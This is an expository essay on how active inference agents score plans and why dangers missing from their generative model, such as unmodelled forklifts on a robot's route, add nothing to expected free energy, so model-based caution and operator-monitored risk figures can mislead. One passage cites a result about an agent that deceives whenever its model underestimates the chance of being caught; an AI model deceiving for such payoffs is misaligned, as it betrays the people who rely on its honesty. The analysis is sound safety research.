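# Model misspecification and unknown unknowns in active inference: what model-based caution misses

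## How an active inference agent scores its actions

An active inference agent uses its own model of the world to estimate how dangerous a plan is, so a danger missing from that model adds nothing to the plan's score.

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, developed largely by Karl Friston and his collaborators. It starts from the idea that a creature stays alive by keeping its sensations within a liveable range, such as a body temperature near 37°C, and it treats perception, learning and action as parts of that task. Researchers use its mathematics to describe brains and to build artificial agents. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, navigation and addictive choice, along with an agent that plays the video game Doom.

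Active inference relies mainly on two quantities, both defined in terms of the agent's model. Variational free energy measures how badly the model fits what the agent has already sensed. Expected free energy scores the actions the agent might take next, and any caution the agent has comes from this score.

### The model and the world

A generative model is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe, together with the hidden causes of those observations. Take an agent that looks after a boiler room. It cannot see the seal inside a valve, which may be sound or worn; that is the hidden state, $s$. It can see whether the floor is dry or wet; that is the observation, $o$. In the standard discrete version the model is a handful of tables. The likelihood, $P(o \mid s)$, gives the chance of each observation in each hidden state. The transitions give the chance that one state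 follows another when the agent takes a particular action, and a further table covers the starting state. For a plan $\pi$ (the literature says "policy"), their product is the whole model:

$$P(o_{1:T}, s_{1:T} \mid \pi) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid s_t)$$

Active inference also expresses the agent's goals as probabilities. A preference distribution, written $P^*$ here, puts high probability on the outcomes the agent should seek and low probability on those it should avoid. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) interpret it as an exponentiated reward. The preference distribution is not a forecast, though the notation can make it look like one. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often use the same symbol for the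 observations an agent prefers and those its model predicts, and that this hides inconsistencies.

The generative process is the real boiler room and its pipes. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines the process as the environment's true rules and the model as the agent's approximation of them, and notes that the two generally differ. One of its experiments shows a harmless form of this mismatch. Ten agents could tell the tiles of a small T-shaped maze apart but did not know where each movement led. All ten failed for the first six episodes. From the 33rd episode onwards they reached the goal almost every time, having counted enough movements to fill in the transition table. Learning worked because the table already had the right rows and columns and only the numbers were wrong, which is not guaranteed in general. Da Costa and colleagues point out that an agent's hidden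 states may not correspond to anything outside it. The world can also contain things for which the agent has no state.

### Comparing two distributions

Both free energies rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{o} Q(o)\,\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P(o)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the agent predicts a dry floor with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.1, while its preferences assign them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence of prediction from preference is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.07 nats, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions.

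The asymmetry is most extreme when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. If a wet floor were in the prediction's support but not in the preferences', the second term would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite. If instead the preferences stay at 0.99 and 0.01 and the prediction leaves out wet floors, the wet term drops out of the sum and the divergence is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. Expected free energy puts the agent's prediction first in the divergence, so an unwanted outcome outside the prediction's support adds almost nothing to the divergence, however strongly the preferences count against it.

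### Variational free energy

Say the agent starts with no idea about the seal, half and half. Its likelihood gives a wet floor probability 0.9 if the seal is worn and 0.2 if it is sound (condensation, perhaps). The floor turns out wet, and the agent needs a new belief $Q(s)$ about the seal. Exact Bayesian updating is out of reach in large models, so active inference looks for the $Q$ that minimises

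$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s) \,\|\, P(s))}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\,\ln P(o \mid s)}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from where it started, and accuracy is how well it accounts for the observation. If the agent stays at 50 percent for a worn seal, complexity is zero and accuracy is −0.86, so $F$ is 0.86 nats. If it moves to 82 percent, the answer Bayes' rule gives, complexity rises to 0.22 but accuracy improves to −0.38, and $F$ falls to 0.60, its lowest possible value.

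The figure of 0.60 comes from the model. Rearranging the formula gives

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)) - \ln P(o)$$

and since a divergence cannot be negative, $F$ can never fall below $-\ln P(o)$. The quantity $P(o)$ is the model evidence, the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Here it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and −ln 0.55 is 0.60. The literature calls $-\ln P(o)$ "surprise", a technical term that implies no feeling on anyone's part. Free energy is thus an upper bound on surprise, or, with the sign turned round, a lower bound on the log of the evidence.

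Better inference brings $F$ closer to this floor, but changing the floor requires a different model. If the water had really come through the roof, a cause the model lacks, the agent would still end up 82 percent sure of a worn seal, and $F$ would still stop at 0.60. A low free energy means that the agent has drawn sound conclusions from its model and that the model gave the data a decent probability, but the model may still lack the right causes.

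### Expected free energy

Planning is different because the observations have not happened yet. The agent has to average over the observations it predicts, which is where the word "expected" comes from. For a single future step, Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, writes the score as three terms:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s \mid \pi) \,\|\, P^*(s))}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,H(P(o \mid s))}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(o \mid s)\,Q(s \mid \pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(\theta \mid o, s) \,\|\, Q(\theta))}_{\text{novelty}}$$

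Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers in its tables, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Lower scores are better. In the usual discrete scheme, the agent scores a plan of several steps by adding up the scores of the steps, and it picks plans with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$.

Risk is the divergence between where the agent predicts the plan will lead and where it would prefer to be.

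Ambiguity is the noise the model expects in the observations when the hidden state is known. An agent that minimises it tends towards states with clear readings. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark. Ambiguity does not measure danger. In the valve example, a worn seal is worse than a sound one but less ambiguous, because it leaves the floor wet nine times in ten, an entropy of 0.33 nats, while a sound seal leaves it wet one time in five, an entropy of 0.50 nats.

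Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about its parameters. It is subtracted from a plan's score, and lower scores are better, so novelty makes a plan more attractive. Agents usually store what they know about a probability table as counts of how often one thing has followed another. With one notional count for each of two outcomes, the formula in Da Costa and colleagues gives one more observation a novelty value of 0.19 nats. With fifty counts each, the value falls to about 0.005, so novelty has less effect as the agent gathers data. Some versions have separate novelty terms for the likelihood and the transitions.

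All three averages are taken over $Q$ and $P$, the agent's own beliefs and likelihood. The generative process does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the score only through what the agent has learned from past observations.

Many papers write risk over outcomes instead, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, P^*(o))$. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) does so, and risk plus ambiguity then equals the expected cost of the outcomes minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. So the agent is curious about what state it is in as well as about parameters. The two versions of risk are not quite interchangeable. Da Costa and colleagues derive one from the other by assuming that a leftover divergence is close to zero, and Champion and colleagues found that a single definition yields both only if the agent's preferences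 over observations are of a limited kind that fits its likelihood. The choice matters little for the problem of missing hazards, because the same model predicts both states and outcomes.

### What "ambiguity" means elsewhere

Neighbouring fields use "ambiguity" differently. In economics, it means not knowing the odds. This usage goes back to a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) describes. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A sensible person might prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies that it is less likely. The person prefers these bets because their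 odds are known.

Ambiguity in the economist's sense can differ completely from the active inference term. If all the balls in an urn have the same colour and nobody knows which, an economist would call a bet on that colour thoroughly ambiguous. An active inference agent that treats the colour as the hidden state would compute an ambiguity of zero, because the colour determines the draw. If the urn instead holds exactly 30 balls of each of three colours, the odds are known, so the economist finds no ambiguity, but the active inference formula gives ln 3 (about 1.1 nats), the maximum for three colours.

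In robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models, "ambiguity" often refers to an ambiguity set, the collection of rival models under which a plan has to work. One rule in economics also uses a set, scoring each bet by the worst probabilities in it. Under that rule, a bet on black in Ellsberg's urn is worth nothing, while a bet on red keeps its one-in-three chance of winning. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* combines the two traditions and distinguishes doubt about how much weight each model deserves from doubt about whether the models themselves are right.

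From here on, "ambiguity" refers only to the noise term in expected free energy, and "uncertainty set" refers to a collection of rival models. "Risk" also needs care, because economists use it for gambles with known odds, while active inference uses it for a divergence from preferences.

### Three grades of model error

Formenti follows Hansen and Marinacci in distinguishing ambiguity, which is doubt about which model in a set is correct, from misspecification, which is the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. For an active inference agent, it helps to divide the errors more finely, by whether and how the agent can use its tables to handle them.

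The mildest error is a wrong number. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten, but the model gives that a probability of 0.01. Each wet day then brings 4.6 nats of surprise, where a correct model would have had 2.3, and the excess over all days, wet and dry, averages 0.14 nats a day. As the agent observes more days, its estimate moves towards the true rate. If learning can reach the right value, the error is ignorance, not misspecification. The model is misspecified if, for example, leaks are more common in winter but it allows only one fixed rate.

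A probability of zero is worse. If the model gives a wet floor zero probability in every state, the first wet day has infinite surprise and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. Nor can any amount of evidence raise a prior of exactly zero. The formalism in Da Costa and colleagues avoids infinite surprise by requiring a strictly positive probability for every outcome on the list. Modellers still write zeros in by hand. In the T-maze of *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, for example, the table linking tiles to readings was zero everywhere off the diagonal.

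The worst case is an outcome for which the model has no category. Suppose the valve leaks gas. The observation table has one row for dry and one for wet, and the floor is dry, so the agent records a dry floor and no particular surprise. The table needs a new row for gas. Correcting the existing probabilities or keeping them all above zero would not help. Friston and colleagues treat the model's structure, meaning the states and links it contains, as a separate kind of unknown. An agent has to select this structure as well as infer states and learn parameters. Adding to the structure is one form of structure learning.

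The gas leak is an unknown unknown, a possibility the model does not represent, rather than one it represents with an uncertain probability. A model can also omit hidden causes, and these omissions are harder to notice when the effects are familiar. If rain leaks through the roof and wets the floor, the agent attributes the water to a worn seal and adds it to the counts, so the error looks to the agent like a slightly wrong number.

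## The case that the score is cautious, and the hazard it misses

Several developers of active inference count caution among its advantages. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, which proposes AI systems that learn a model of the world and of other agents' preferences. They argue that the risk term steers an agent away from outcomes that are improbable under its preferences, while the ambiguity term leads it to seek observations that reveal the state of the world and so improve its estimate of the risk. In an unfamiliar setting, the agent mainly seeks information at first and turns to its goals once it knows enough. Their example is an AI assistant that asks what the user meant before it starts work.

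In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) go further and call the framework "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". A user can write the agent's goals explicitly into its model, every difference in behaviour comes from a difference in the model, and the score favours risk-averse choices, which they consider crucial in work such as robot-assisted surgery. In *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, Da Costa, Lanillos and colleagues (2022) add practical benefits. Planning produces an explicit figure for risk, an operator can monitor the planning and take back control, and a robot that is unsure of its situation should ask the user for guidance.

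De Vries (2026) gives an engineer's version of the case in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. He argues that an agent representing its uncertainty as a single "surprise" number can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. An agent with explicit beliefs about hidden states can compare plans by how much uncertainty each would remove. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn to maximise a reward, can behave similarly, but de Vries points out that designers often have to add this behaviour as a separate component.

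This case rests more on mathematics than on experiments. De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons, and Da Costa and Gavenčiak's group describe their alignment proposals as conceptual, since nobody has yet built the agents those proposals require.

### Why the risk term avoids bad outcomes

The mathematical argument starts from the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, where the agent's prediction comes first. Statisticians call this the reverse KL divergence and describe it as mode-seeking, because it favours a prediction concentrated on one peak of the target over one spread across everything the target covers.

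Suppose a robot may pass a pillar on the left or right but should not hit it. Its preferences are 0.495 for left, 0.495 for right and 0.01 for a collision. A plan that is certain to pass on the left has a risk of ln(1/0.495), or 0.70 nats. A clumsy plan that ends in each of the three outcomes a third of the time has a risk of 0.91 nats, so the robot goes left. The collision term contributes 1.17 nats to the clumsy plan's risk, and the other two terms are negative. If the distributions were swapped, the clumsy plan would score 0.36 and the safe one would score infinity, because it never passes on the right, which the preferences also allow.

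Splitting the divergence in two shows where the penalty comes from:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P^*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o)}\left[-\ln P^*(o)\right]}_{\text{average cost}} - \underbrace{H(Q)}_{\text{spread of outcomes}}$$

Each outcome has a penalty of $-\ln P^*(o)$, and the agent averages these penalties over its own predictions. The penalty is 2.3 nats for an outcome with a preferred probability of 0.1, 6.9 for 0.001, and 13.8 for 0.000001. It has no upper limit, so a designer can penalize an outcome as heavily as they like.

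Da Costa and Zhao's group illustrate the effect on behaviour with a T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays $1,000 per time step and the other costs $1,000, but the agent does not know which is which. A cue in the bottom arm tells it. An agent that reads the cue first is certain to end with $1,000, while one that tries a top arm straight away ends with either $2,000 or nothing, which is the same on average. An agent that maximises expected reward picks its first move at random. One that also values information leaves the middle but has no preference between the cue and the top arms, since all three reveal which arm pays. According to the paper, the active inference agent goes to the cue.

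The same paper acknowledges that the other two agents would do the same if their rewards were changed slightly, with a $1 charge for waiting in the middle and the loss counted as $1,001. But it objects that nobody can say whether the right figure is $1,001 or $1,005, and that the choice could matter in a complicated environment.

That objection applies to preferences too. The average-cost part of the formula treats a gamble as an expected-reward calculation would, and the other part makes gambles slightly more attractive. If the log of each preferred probability equals the dollar reward plus a constant, an even gamble between winning and losing $1,000 scores 0.69 nats better than a certain zero. So the order of the distributions does not by itself make an agent averse to losses. Someone has to set the preferred probability of the loss low enough. The logarithm makes a severe penalty easy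 to express, but the penalty's effect on the score still depends on the probability the model assigns to the outcome.

### Two routes

A delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. Each trip ends in one of three ways: the robot reaches the goal on time, arrives late, or injures someone. Its preferences over goal, delay and harm are (0.90, 0.099, 0.001). Its model predicts probabilities of (0.95, 0.05, 0) for the short route and (0.80, 0.20, 0) for the long one.

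The robot can always tell which outcome has occurred, so ambiguity is zero. It also treats its probability tables as settled, so novelty is zero. Only risk remains, and here it is the same whether computed over hidden states or over outcomes. An outcome with a predicted probability of zero adds nothing to the risk.

| | Goal | Delay | Harm | Risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, as modelled | 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.051 | 0.05 ln(0.05/0.099) = −0.034 | 0 | 0.017 |
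| Long route, as modelled | 0.80 ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.094 | 0.20 ln(0.20/0.099) = 0.141 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Short route, in truth | 0.90 ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 | 0.05 ln(0.05/0.099) = −0.034 | 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) = 0.196 | 0.161 |

The short route has the lower modelled risk, 0.017 against 0.046, so a robot that always takes the best-scoring plan takes it. (A robot that chose with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$ would take it only 50.7 percent of the time, because the gap is small. Many versions multiply the scores by a "precision", which stands for the agent's confidence in its plans. At a precision of 100, the figure is 95 percent.)

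Suppose the short route passes a loading bay where forklifts reverse out without warning, and the model doesn't include forklifts. The true outcome probabilities are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The true risk is then 0.161 nats, more than three times that of the long route if the model is right about the long route. Over a thousand trips, the robot would injure someone about fifty times, compared with once under its preferred outcome distribution. With the correct probabilities, it would have taken the long route.

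The robot is cautious about harm that its model predicts. If the model shifts 0.5 percent of the probability on the short route from the goal to harm, that route's risk is 0.020 nats, still below the long route's 0.046. The two routes tie at about 1.7 percent, and above that the robot takes the long one. The predicted probability of harm could therefore be nearly three times lower than the true 5 percent, and the robot would still take the safer route. This margin supports the claim of built-in caution for hazards that are roughly known.

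Including harm in the model at a very small probability does not give the same protection. If the model predicts harm on one trip in a thousand, the modelled risk of the short route is 0.016 nats. This is slightly lower than if it predicted no harm, because the agent's preferences already assign harm at least that much probability. Keeping every probability above zero prevents infinite surprise after an accident but does not change the agent's choice beforehand.

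### Why a stronger dislike of harm changes nothing

An obvious repair is to make the robot dislike harm more. Let $\varepsilon$ be the preferred probability of harm, and divide the remainder between goal and delay in the same ratio as before, 100 to 11. For any plan whose predicted probability of harm is zero, the risk becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{o \,\in\, \{\text{goal, delay}\}} Q(o)\ln\frac{Q(o)}{R(o)} \;-\; \ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

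where $R$ is (100/111, 11/111). The sum does not contain $\varepsilon$. The last term does, but it is the same for every such plan, so it cannot change their order.

| Preferred probability of harm | Short route, as modelled | Long route, as modelled | Short route, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.161 |
| One in a million | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.506 |
| One in a trillion | 0.016 | 0.045 | 1.197 |

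As the dislike of harm grows, the true risk rises sevenfold, while both modelled risks fall by about a thousandth of a nat and the gap between them stays the same. The modelled risks fall because the preferred probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the designer takes from harm goes to outcomes the model predicts. If the preferences ruled harm out altogether, the true risk would be infinite, but the robot would still take the short route.

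A stronger dislike of harm helps when the predicted probability of harm is above zero. With a preferred probability of one in a million, the robot switches to the long route once the predicted probability reaches about 0.4 percent, instead of 1.7 percent. But preferences only multiply the effect of a prediction, so a stronger dislike changes nothing here, where the model predicts no harm.

Swapping the two distributions would not help either. The preferences allow a little harm and the model predicts none, so both routes would be penalized for a lack of harm. Both scores would be infinite, and the robot could not use them to tell the routes apart.

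In this example the robot does have a category for harm, and its preferences count heavily against it. This matters for a more ambitious safeguard that Da Costa and colleagues sketch in *Possible Principles*, a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. The agent's preferences concern a single variable, the harm that another agent suffers, whatever the cause, so a designer would not have to list every kind of accident. But the agent needs a model of the causes to predict how much harm a plan will do, and the paper says that doing this properly would require representing many other variables. If forklifts are not among them, the agent predicts no harm from forklifts, and its First Law has no effect on the choice of route.

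### What the ambiguity term measures

The second term does not cover this kind of ignorance, despite being called "ambiguity". *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) explains in its methods section that the ambiguity in expected free energy concerns the likelihood mapping and is "not ambiguity about the generative model". Friston, who co-wrote *Possible Principles* and the robotics paper, is also an author of this one. The distinction matters there because the paper proposes a different method, which plans against the worst model in an uncertainty set.

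In the two-route example, ambiguity is zero although the model is badly wrong. Zero ambiguity means only that the robot would recognise an injury at once. Noisier sensors would not make the term respond to the hazard either. Suppose the cameras fail in a collision, so that the harm state has an observation entropy of 1.1 nats. Since the true probability of harm is 0.05, the true average ambiguity would rise by 0.05 × 1.1, or 0.055 nats. The ambiguity the robot calculates would stay at zero, because it weights the 1.1 nats by its own predicted probability of harm, which is zero.

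The idea that seeking information improves the estimate of risk is stronger, provided that the model represents the relevant hidden state. If the robot's model includes a state for whether forklifts are moving in the bay, with a 5 percent probability that they are, a camera check that settles the matter is worth 0.20 nats of expected information. The version of the score that rewards learning about hidden states counts this in the check's favour. If the probability is zero, or the state does not exist, the same check is worth nothing. The assistant that asks clarifying questions has the same limit. It will ask whether "the usual hotel" means the one in Paris or the one in Lyon if its model contains both readings, but if the model contains only Paris, it will book that room without asking. De Vries is right that an agent with explicit beliefs can identify what it is uncertain about, but only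 among the states it represents.

The example sets novelty to zero, and whether novelty could send the robot to investigate is a separate question.

### The reply: caution relative to a good model

Defenders of active inference can answer that nobody promised otherwise. Da Costa and colleagues write in *Possible Principles* that an agent's behaviour depends only on its generative model, so the task is to choose the right kind of model, which they call "an open problem" and make the subject of their paper. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, also by Da Costa and colleagues, notes that the framework does not specify which representations highly intelligent behaviour requires. The robotics paper lists learning the model from data as work still to be done. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves guarantees for active inference agents under stated conditions, but warns users against reading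 them as "blanket safety assurances" because they rest on modelling assumptions.

The reply also has a longer history in the field. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, argue that "optimal" should mean optimal given the agent's own model, whatever the environment is like. They simulated a game in which a player can accept a small offer of 9 to 35 pence or wait for one of 80 pence, at the risk of losing the small offer and getting nothing. Simulated players who underestimated the chance of losing the offer waited longer and took more risk, because they reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about the hazard. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that some pathological gambling works this way, but they had not yet tested this on patients.

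This reply is consistent, but it implies that the score cannot show whether an agent is acting safely, because the score is just as low when the model leaves out the forklifts as when the model is good. The claim that "expected free energy promotes cautious behaviour" then holds only if the model is good, and most of the work of making the agent safe goes into meeting that condition. An operator can monitor the explicit risk figure, but in this example it is only 0.017 nats because the robot's model leaves out the forklifts, so it would mislead the operator as well as the robot.

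A good model also has to do more than fit past data well. With a 5 percent chance of harm per trip, the robot has a 36 percent chance of completing its first twenty trips without an injury. If it does, a model that leaves out harm will fit those trips better than one with the true rate.

None of this makes active inference worse than its rivals. A reward maximiser with the same model would take the same short route, and an active inference agent at least has explicit tables, so an engineer who thinks of forklifts can check whether the tables include them and see that they don't. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for agents that simply maximise expected utility. Their agent can be honest for a safe payoff or deceive for a larger one, with some chance of being caught. It can only consider values for this chance within a fixed range, and as it gathers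 experience, its belief settles on the value in that range nearest the truth.

Suppose honesty is worth 5 to an agent, successful deception 10 and getting caught −40. Deception is better than honesty only if the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. If the true chance is 30 percent but the agent's model allows only chances up to 5 percent, its belief settles at 5 percent. It expects to gain 7.5 from each deception but loses 5 on average. Raising the true chance to 90 percent would not change its behaviour, because its belief is already as high as its model allows.

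## Whether curiosity corrects a wrong model

The robot in the two-route example treats its probability tables as settled, so it has nothing to learn about them. Defenders of active inference can fairly object that this leaves out learning, which is a large part of the theory. A full active inference agent keeps revising its tables, and the novelty term draws it towards whatever it knows least about. If its model of the short route is wrong, it should eventually find out.

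Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*. They describe a trap they call a "bad bootstrap", in which an agent that only pursues its goals uses its current model to choose where to go, and collects data only there. If the model goes wrong early on, the data from those places can entrench the error. They simulated the trap with simple agents based loosely on a bacterium that steers by chemical gradients. Some agents that pursued only their goals settled into poor behaviour. Agents that sought only information learned accurate, exhaustive models but used their data inefficiently. Active inference agents, which pursued both goals and information, learned small models suited to the task and avoided the trap.

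Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, found that agents solved a maze only if they both sought information and could adapt their later moves to it. In the maze, one of two squares gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, a safe exit gives a reward of 0.33, and a cue shows which square is which. Agents with no information-seeking term did not look for the cue. Agents that sought information but had to fix their later moves in advance could not use the cue reliably.

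In that maze the model already included both possibilities, and the agent only had to find out which one was true. Tschantz and colleagues likewise describe novelty as a way to find and act on "known unknowns".

### Learning by counting

For each row of a probability table, the agent keeps Dirichlet counts, named after the Dirichlet distribution, which describes beliefs about a set of probabilities. The estimated probability of an outcome is its count divided by the row's total. Each new observation adds one to the matching count. If the hidden state is uncertain, the agent splits that one between the possible states according to their probabilities. For example, an agent that sees a wet floor and is 82 percent sure of a worn seal adds 0.82 to "wet, worn" and 0.18 to "wet, sound". The starting counts represent imagined past observations. Counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a probability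 of one half, but one more observation moves the first estimate to two thirds and barely changes the second.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, write novelty as a difference between two entropies:

$$\text{Novelty} = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(p)]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the agent's average prediction and $p$ is a table drawn from its beliefs. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true probabilities. With counts of (1, 1), the terms are 0.69 and 0.50 nats, and their difference is the same 0.19 as before. With $m$ possible outcomes and a total count of $n$, novelty is at most $(m-1)/(n+1)$, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

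Suppose the delivery robot can now learn. It has taken the long route 100 times and the short route 20 times without an injury, and its counts match the probabilities it had before. Its preferences for goal, delay and harm are still (0.90, 0.099, 0.001).

| Counts for goal, delay, harm | Predicted harm | Risk | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route (80, 20, 0) | 0 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.041 |
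| Short route (19, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.017 | 0.021 | −0.004 |
| Short route (19, 1, 0.1) | 0.5% | 0.020 | 0.030 | −0.010 |
| Short route (19, 1, 1) | 4.8% | 0.154 | 0.040 | 0.114 |

The robot knows less about the short route, and this novelty lowers the route's score. Lower scores are better, so the short route's lead widens.

### Doubt as an attraction

In the third row of the table, harm has a tenth of a count. This makes the short route more attractive than when the robot thought harm impossible, because novelty rises by 0.009 nats and risk by only 0.003. An injury would raise the robot's estimated probability of harm from 0.5 to 5.2 percent, and the score counts the chance of such a large revision as a benefit of the plan.

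The effect depends on the preferences. If the preferred probability of harm is one in a million, the same tenth of a count adds 0.037 nats of risk, which easily outweighs the novelty. But the novelty term never changes sign, so doubt about the model's parameters always makes a plan more attractive, whereas robust control penalizes a plan for doubt about its model. Curiosity is a sound policy when a bad outcome wastes little more than time, but when the outcome is an injury, it rewards the agent for risking the injury to learn about it.

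### Outcomes with no category

In the second row of the table, harm has a count of zero. Novelty is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts, so an outcome with a predicted probability of zero contributes nothing to it, however much the agent would learn if it happened. The upper bound $(m-1)/(n+1)$ also excludes such outcomes, because $m$ counts only those with nonzero probability. If the agent expects only one outcome, novelty is zero, regardless of what else could actually happen.

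Many versions of the score multiply expected information by a curiosity weight, so increasing that weight has no effect when the expected information is zero.

The strongest theorem in favour of curiosity has the same limit. *Curiosity is Knowledge* studies an agent that chooses queries by weighing expected information against expected cost. The weight $\beta$ is large enough if

$$\beta \;\ge\; \min_x \frac{\text{expected cost of query } x}{\text{expected information from query } x}$$

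This means that at least one available query must be worth its cost. If the observations also separate the true candidate from the others well enough, the theorem limits the average probability that the agent gives to wrong candidates over the run, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This guarantee of self-correction assumes that the truth is one of the candidates. If it is not, the agent's beliefs have no true candidate to converge on. The paper acknowledges that its results can degrade under misspecification. Its synthetic tests deliberately excluded uncontrolled model mismatch, and in the runs that varied the starting belief, the true state had a prior probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.7.

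The robot can still learn about a missing category after an accident. Suppose its software has a place to record injuries, and a forklift hits someone on the next trip. Strict Bayesian updating cannot move a probability off zero, but software that adds one to the injury count can. The robot is then in the last row of the table. It predicts harm on 4.8 percent of trips, very near the true 5 percent, and switches to the long route at once. The model is corrected, but only after someone has been hurt, and curiosity contributed only by making the route where the injury happened look better.

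If the robot had no way to record the injury, it would not learn even this. Friston and colleagues extend curiosity to the structure of the model by rewarding plans that help tell rival models apart, but here too the agent must already have the rival models.

### When curiosity fades too fast

Suppose the injury was a freak event and the short route is safe. A robot that always takes the best-scoring plan will never discover this. Trips on the long route teach it nothing about the short one, so the short route's score stays at 0.114, while the long route's score never rises above about 0.046 if that route's rates hold steady. Curiosity fails to correct the model here, even though the model has a category for every outcome and only a number is wrong.

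Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen to curious agents quite generally. They use a tabular Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent does not know these probabilities and plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. It also uses a state abstraction, which sorts many detailed states into a few groups, and treats each group as one state.

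The theorems concern regret, the reward the agent loses compared with an agent that knows the odds and plays optimally:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^* - V^{\pi_k} \right)$$

$V^*$ is the best achievable expected reward in an episode and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected reward of the agent's policy in episode $k$. The average loss per episode stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $K$, but approaches zero as $K$ increases if regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

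Regret measures lost reward and is a poor measure of harm. Rewards can't fall below zero and every episode starts afresh, so an injury can lose the agent at most one episode's reward.

Kandemir and Çelikok compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a margin for estimation error to the value of each action. Both agents use the same abstraction and counts, and when both always take the action with the highest value, they differ only in their exploration bonus. After $N$ visits, an estimate of an action's value is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but novelty, the bonus in active inference, falls as $1/N$. Between the hundredth visit and the ten-thousandth, the error shrinks tenfold and novelty shrinks a hundredfold. Novelty therefore eventually becomes too small to offset an underestimate caused by unlucky outcomes.

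Kandemir and Çelikok's example has two actions. The risky one gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.5. The safe one always gives slightly less. With a weight of 1 on novelty and the smallest starting prior the theorem allows, the safe reward is 0.496875 under their formulas. If the agent tries the risky action 800 times, there is about a one in four chance that it gets a reward of 1 at most 390 times. In that case the average reward is at most 0.4875, and the novelty bonus and the prior together add at most 0.00625. The total is below the safe reward, so the agent chooses the safe action and never tries the better one again. Kandemir and Çelikok call this a lock-out, and it makes expected regret grow in proportion to $K$.

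An agent that chooses plans with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$ always has some chance of trying each action, so it never permanently stops trying the best one. But at a fixed precision, the chance of choosing worse actions does not shrink toward zero over time, so the agent keeps choosing them at a steady rate and its regret grows linearly too.

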